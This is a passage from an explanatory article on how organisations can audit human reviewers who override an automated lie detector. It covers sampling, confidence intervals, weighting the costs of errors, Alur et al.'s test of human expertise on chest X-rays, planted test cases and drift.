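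Breaches will be hard to prove. Laux and Ruschemeier note that one can rarely prove bias from a single decision, and that for many decisions nobody knows the right answer. In a trial, for instance, the only check on a verdict is another legal procedure. They expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine records of oversight decisions, including how quickly people made each decision.

### How can an organisation test its reviewers?

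The organisation should record the detector's score and verdict before the reviewer acts. Otherwise, nobody can tell afterwards what the reviewer changed.

The organisation then has to establish the truth about a random sample of statements, including ones it cleared. Most organisations investigate only what they suspect, so they never learn about the lies they believed. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) calls this the selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. The investigators shouldn't know what the detector or the reviewer decided, because either decision could sway them.

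The next step is to compare the detector's verdicts with the final ones on the same statements. Only overrides can make their accuracy differ, so an organisation with a small budget could investigate every override and a random sample of the other statements. It needs the sample to estimate how many lies the detector and the reviewer both missed, and it must give each sampled statement more weight to account for those it left out.

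Suppose the organisation logs 1,000 statements and gets the same result as in the invented override example, with 80 corrections among 200 overrides. The standard error of that 40% share is

√(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 200) = 0.035

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 33% to 47%. The whole interval is below 50%, so the overrides lower accuracy. The best estimate of the loss is 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 7 points.

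A small audit may not show whether the reviewers are doing harm or good. If 20 of only 50 overrides were corrections, the share would again be 40%, but the interval would run from 26% to 54%. The simple formula also assumes that the overrides are independent, so the interval would be too narrow if one careless reviewer made most of them.

These records only measure whether reviewers improve on the machine. To test whether the machine's advice improves reviewers' decisions, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* proposes giving them the advice on a random selection of cases and withholding it on the rest. A human still makes every decision, so an organisation can run this test even where the law forbids letting the machine decide. The results also give a range for how well the machine would do alone.

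### What if a false accusation is five times as bad?

The answer now depends on the direction of the overrides, so the audit should count clearances and added accusations separately. The 200 overrides might divide as follows, with a missed lie weighted 1 and a false accusation weighted 5.

| What the reviewer did | Overrides | Corrections | New errors | Effect on correct verdicts | Effect on total cost |
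|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared a flagged statement | 150 | 65 | 85 | 20 fewer | 85 − (65 × 5) = −240 |
| Flagged a cleared statement | 50 | 15 | 35 | 20 fewer | (35 × 5) − 15 = +160 |
| Total | 200 | 80 | 120 | 40 fewer | −80 |

Overall, the reviewers make the system less accurate but reduce the cost of its errors by 80. At these costs, clearing a flag is worthwhile if more than one in six of the cleared writers is honest, and 43% are. Adding a flag is worthwhile only if more than five in six of the newly accused are lying, but only 30% are. The organisation should therefore let its reviewers clear flags but not add them, which would save 240 instead of 80.

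If a missed lie were five times as bad as a false accusation, the recommendation would reverse. The added flags would reduce total harm by 40 units, and the clearances would increase it by 360. An organisation should therefore decide how bad each error is before it sees the results, since it could otherwise choose weights that justify its present arrangement.

Even a saving of 240 doesn't prove that the reviewers have any skill. If 43% of the detector's flags were false, clearing 150 of them at random would produce the same saving on average. The fair comparison is with a higher cut-off that removes the 150 flags with the lowest scores. If 90 of those were false, raising the cut-off would prevent 90 false accusations but miss 60 more lies, for a saving of 390.

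### Does the reviewer know anything the machine doesn't?

A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine may still have information that it lacks. Alur, Raghavan and Shah devised a test for this in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024). It sorts cases into groups within which no model in a chosen class can predict which cases will turn out positive. If a reviewer's judgements still correlate with the truth within such a group, the reviewer knows something that none of those models has captured.

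The test measures this with the covariance between the person's judgements and the truth, which is zero if the two are unrelated. Alur and colleagues prove that a simple formula using the person's judgement reduces the average squared error within the group, compared with any model in the class, by at least

4 × (covariance)²

apart from a small allowance for groups that the models can still separate slightly. If the covariance is zero, the formula ignores the person.

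They applied the test to 500 chest X-rays, using eight leading models from a public competition to diagnose atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. Three radiologists were about as accurate as the models overall. But all eight models flagged the same 148 patients, nearly 30% of the total, and the radiologists could partly tell which of these patients did not have atelectasis. The reported rates imply that 106 of the 148 had it and 42 did not.

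| | Ill patients flagged (of 106) | Well patients cleared (of 42) | Accuracy | Saving if a false alarm costs 5 and a missed case 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight models | 106 | 0 | 71.6% | |
| First radiologist | 89 | 18 | 72.3% | 73 |
| Second radiologist | 77 | 20 | 65.5% | 71 |
| Third radiologist | 99 | 8 | 72.3% | 33 |

The first radiologist's decisions add some information, but not much. The radiologist cleared 43% of the well patients and only 16% of the ill ones, which random clearing would not produce. Giving every patient in the group the same 71.6% chance of illness results in a squared error of 0.203. The covariance is about 0.055, so the formula guarantees a reduction of about 0.012.

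Letting the first radiologist decide these cases would hardly change the number of correct diagnoses, since it would fix 18 errors and introduce 17. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of error is. A hospital that considers a missed case even slightly worse than a false alarm would do better to follow the models. The second radiologist would lower accuracy by 6 points, but would still greatly reduce the total harm from errors if false alarms were five times as bad as missed cases.

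The experiment's result is less certain for two reasons. The models gave yes-or-no verdicts, so their underlying scores might have separated some of these patients. The "truth" was the majority opinion of five other radiologists, who may make some of the same mistakes. An audit of lie detection has a similar weakness if the investigators only reread the statements, since they could be as trusting as the reviewers.

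The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so doctors who can examine the patient might add more. In a second experiment, people looked at photographs of groups and guessed whether each group had escaped from a puzzle room. An algorithm was right 72.2% of the time, and the best-performing set of people 67.3%. Although the people were less accurate, they still had something to add, because their guesses helped predict which groups had escaped among photographs that the algorithm had scored alike.

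A fraud department could run a rough version of the test by grouping statements with nearly the same suspicion score. Within a group, a reviewer can't do well by copying the detector. If the statements the reviewer calls lies are more likely to be lies than the rest of the group, the reviewer is adding information to the score, and the department can send statements with similar scores to people. Otherwise, the reviewer is adding nothing. A better detector might pick up the same information, though, so the rough version shows only that the reviewer adds something to the present one.

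### Rare lies, planted cases and drift

When lies are rare, a random sample of cleared statements may contain none. If investigators check 300 cleared statements and find no lies, the true share could be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Among 100,000 cleared statements, that would be 1,000 missed lies. Investigators can find more lies for the same effort by checking more of the statements that the detector scored as likely lies, but the analysis then has to correct for the uneven sampling. The sample also needs some low-scoring statements, because without them the audit would miss the lies that the detector is worst at recognising.

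An organisation can also plant statements it knows to be false and count how many the system catches. This gives plenty of lies to measure, but they may not resemble real ones. Employees who invent insurance claims for the test have no money at stake and may write in similar ways, which could make their claims easier or harder to detect. The test also measures false accusations only if the organisation adds statements it knows to be honest.

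Planting lies can also change how reviewers behave. If 1% of statements are lies, adding 42 false ones to every 1,000 raises the share to about 5%. If Street is right, reviewers who know about the increase should guess "lie" more often, and if Levine is right, knowing that tests exist could be enough to make them suspicious. Either way, they may catch more lies during the test than they normally would, but they may also accuse more honest people. The organisation should therefore measure both error rates with and without planted cases.

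An audit covers only the detector and statements in use at the time. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the kinds of cases stay the same, but liars may learn what a detector looks for, and a supplier may update its software. A detector that was right 69% of the time could then fall below 60%, the level below which the reviewers in the earlier example start to help. The organisation should therefore keep investigating a small random sample of statements every month, even if it has stopped using reviewers, and repeat the full audit when the detector's accuracy changes or a new version arrives.
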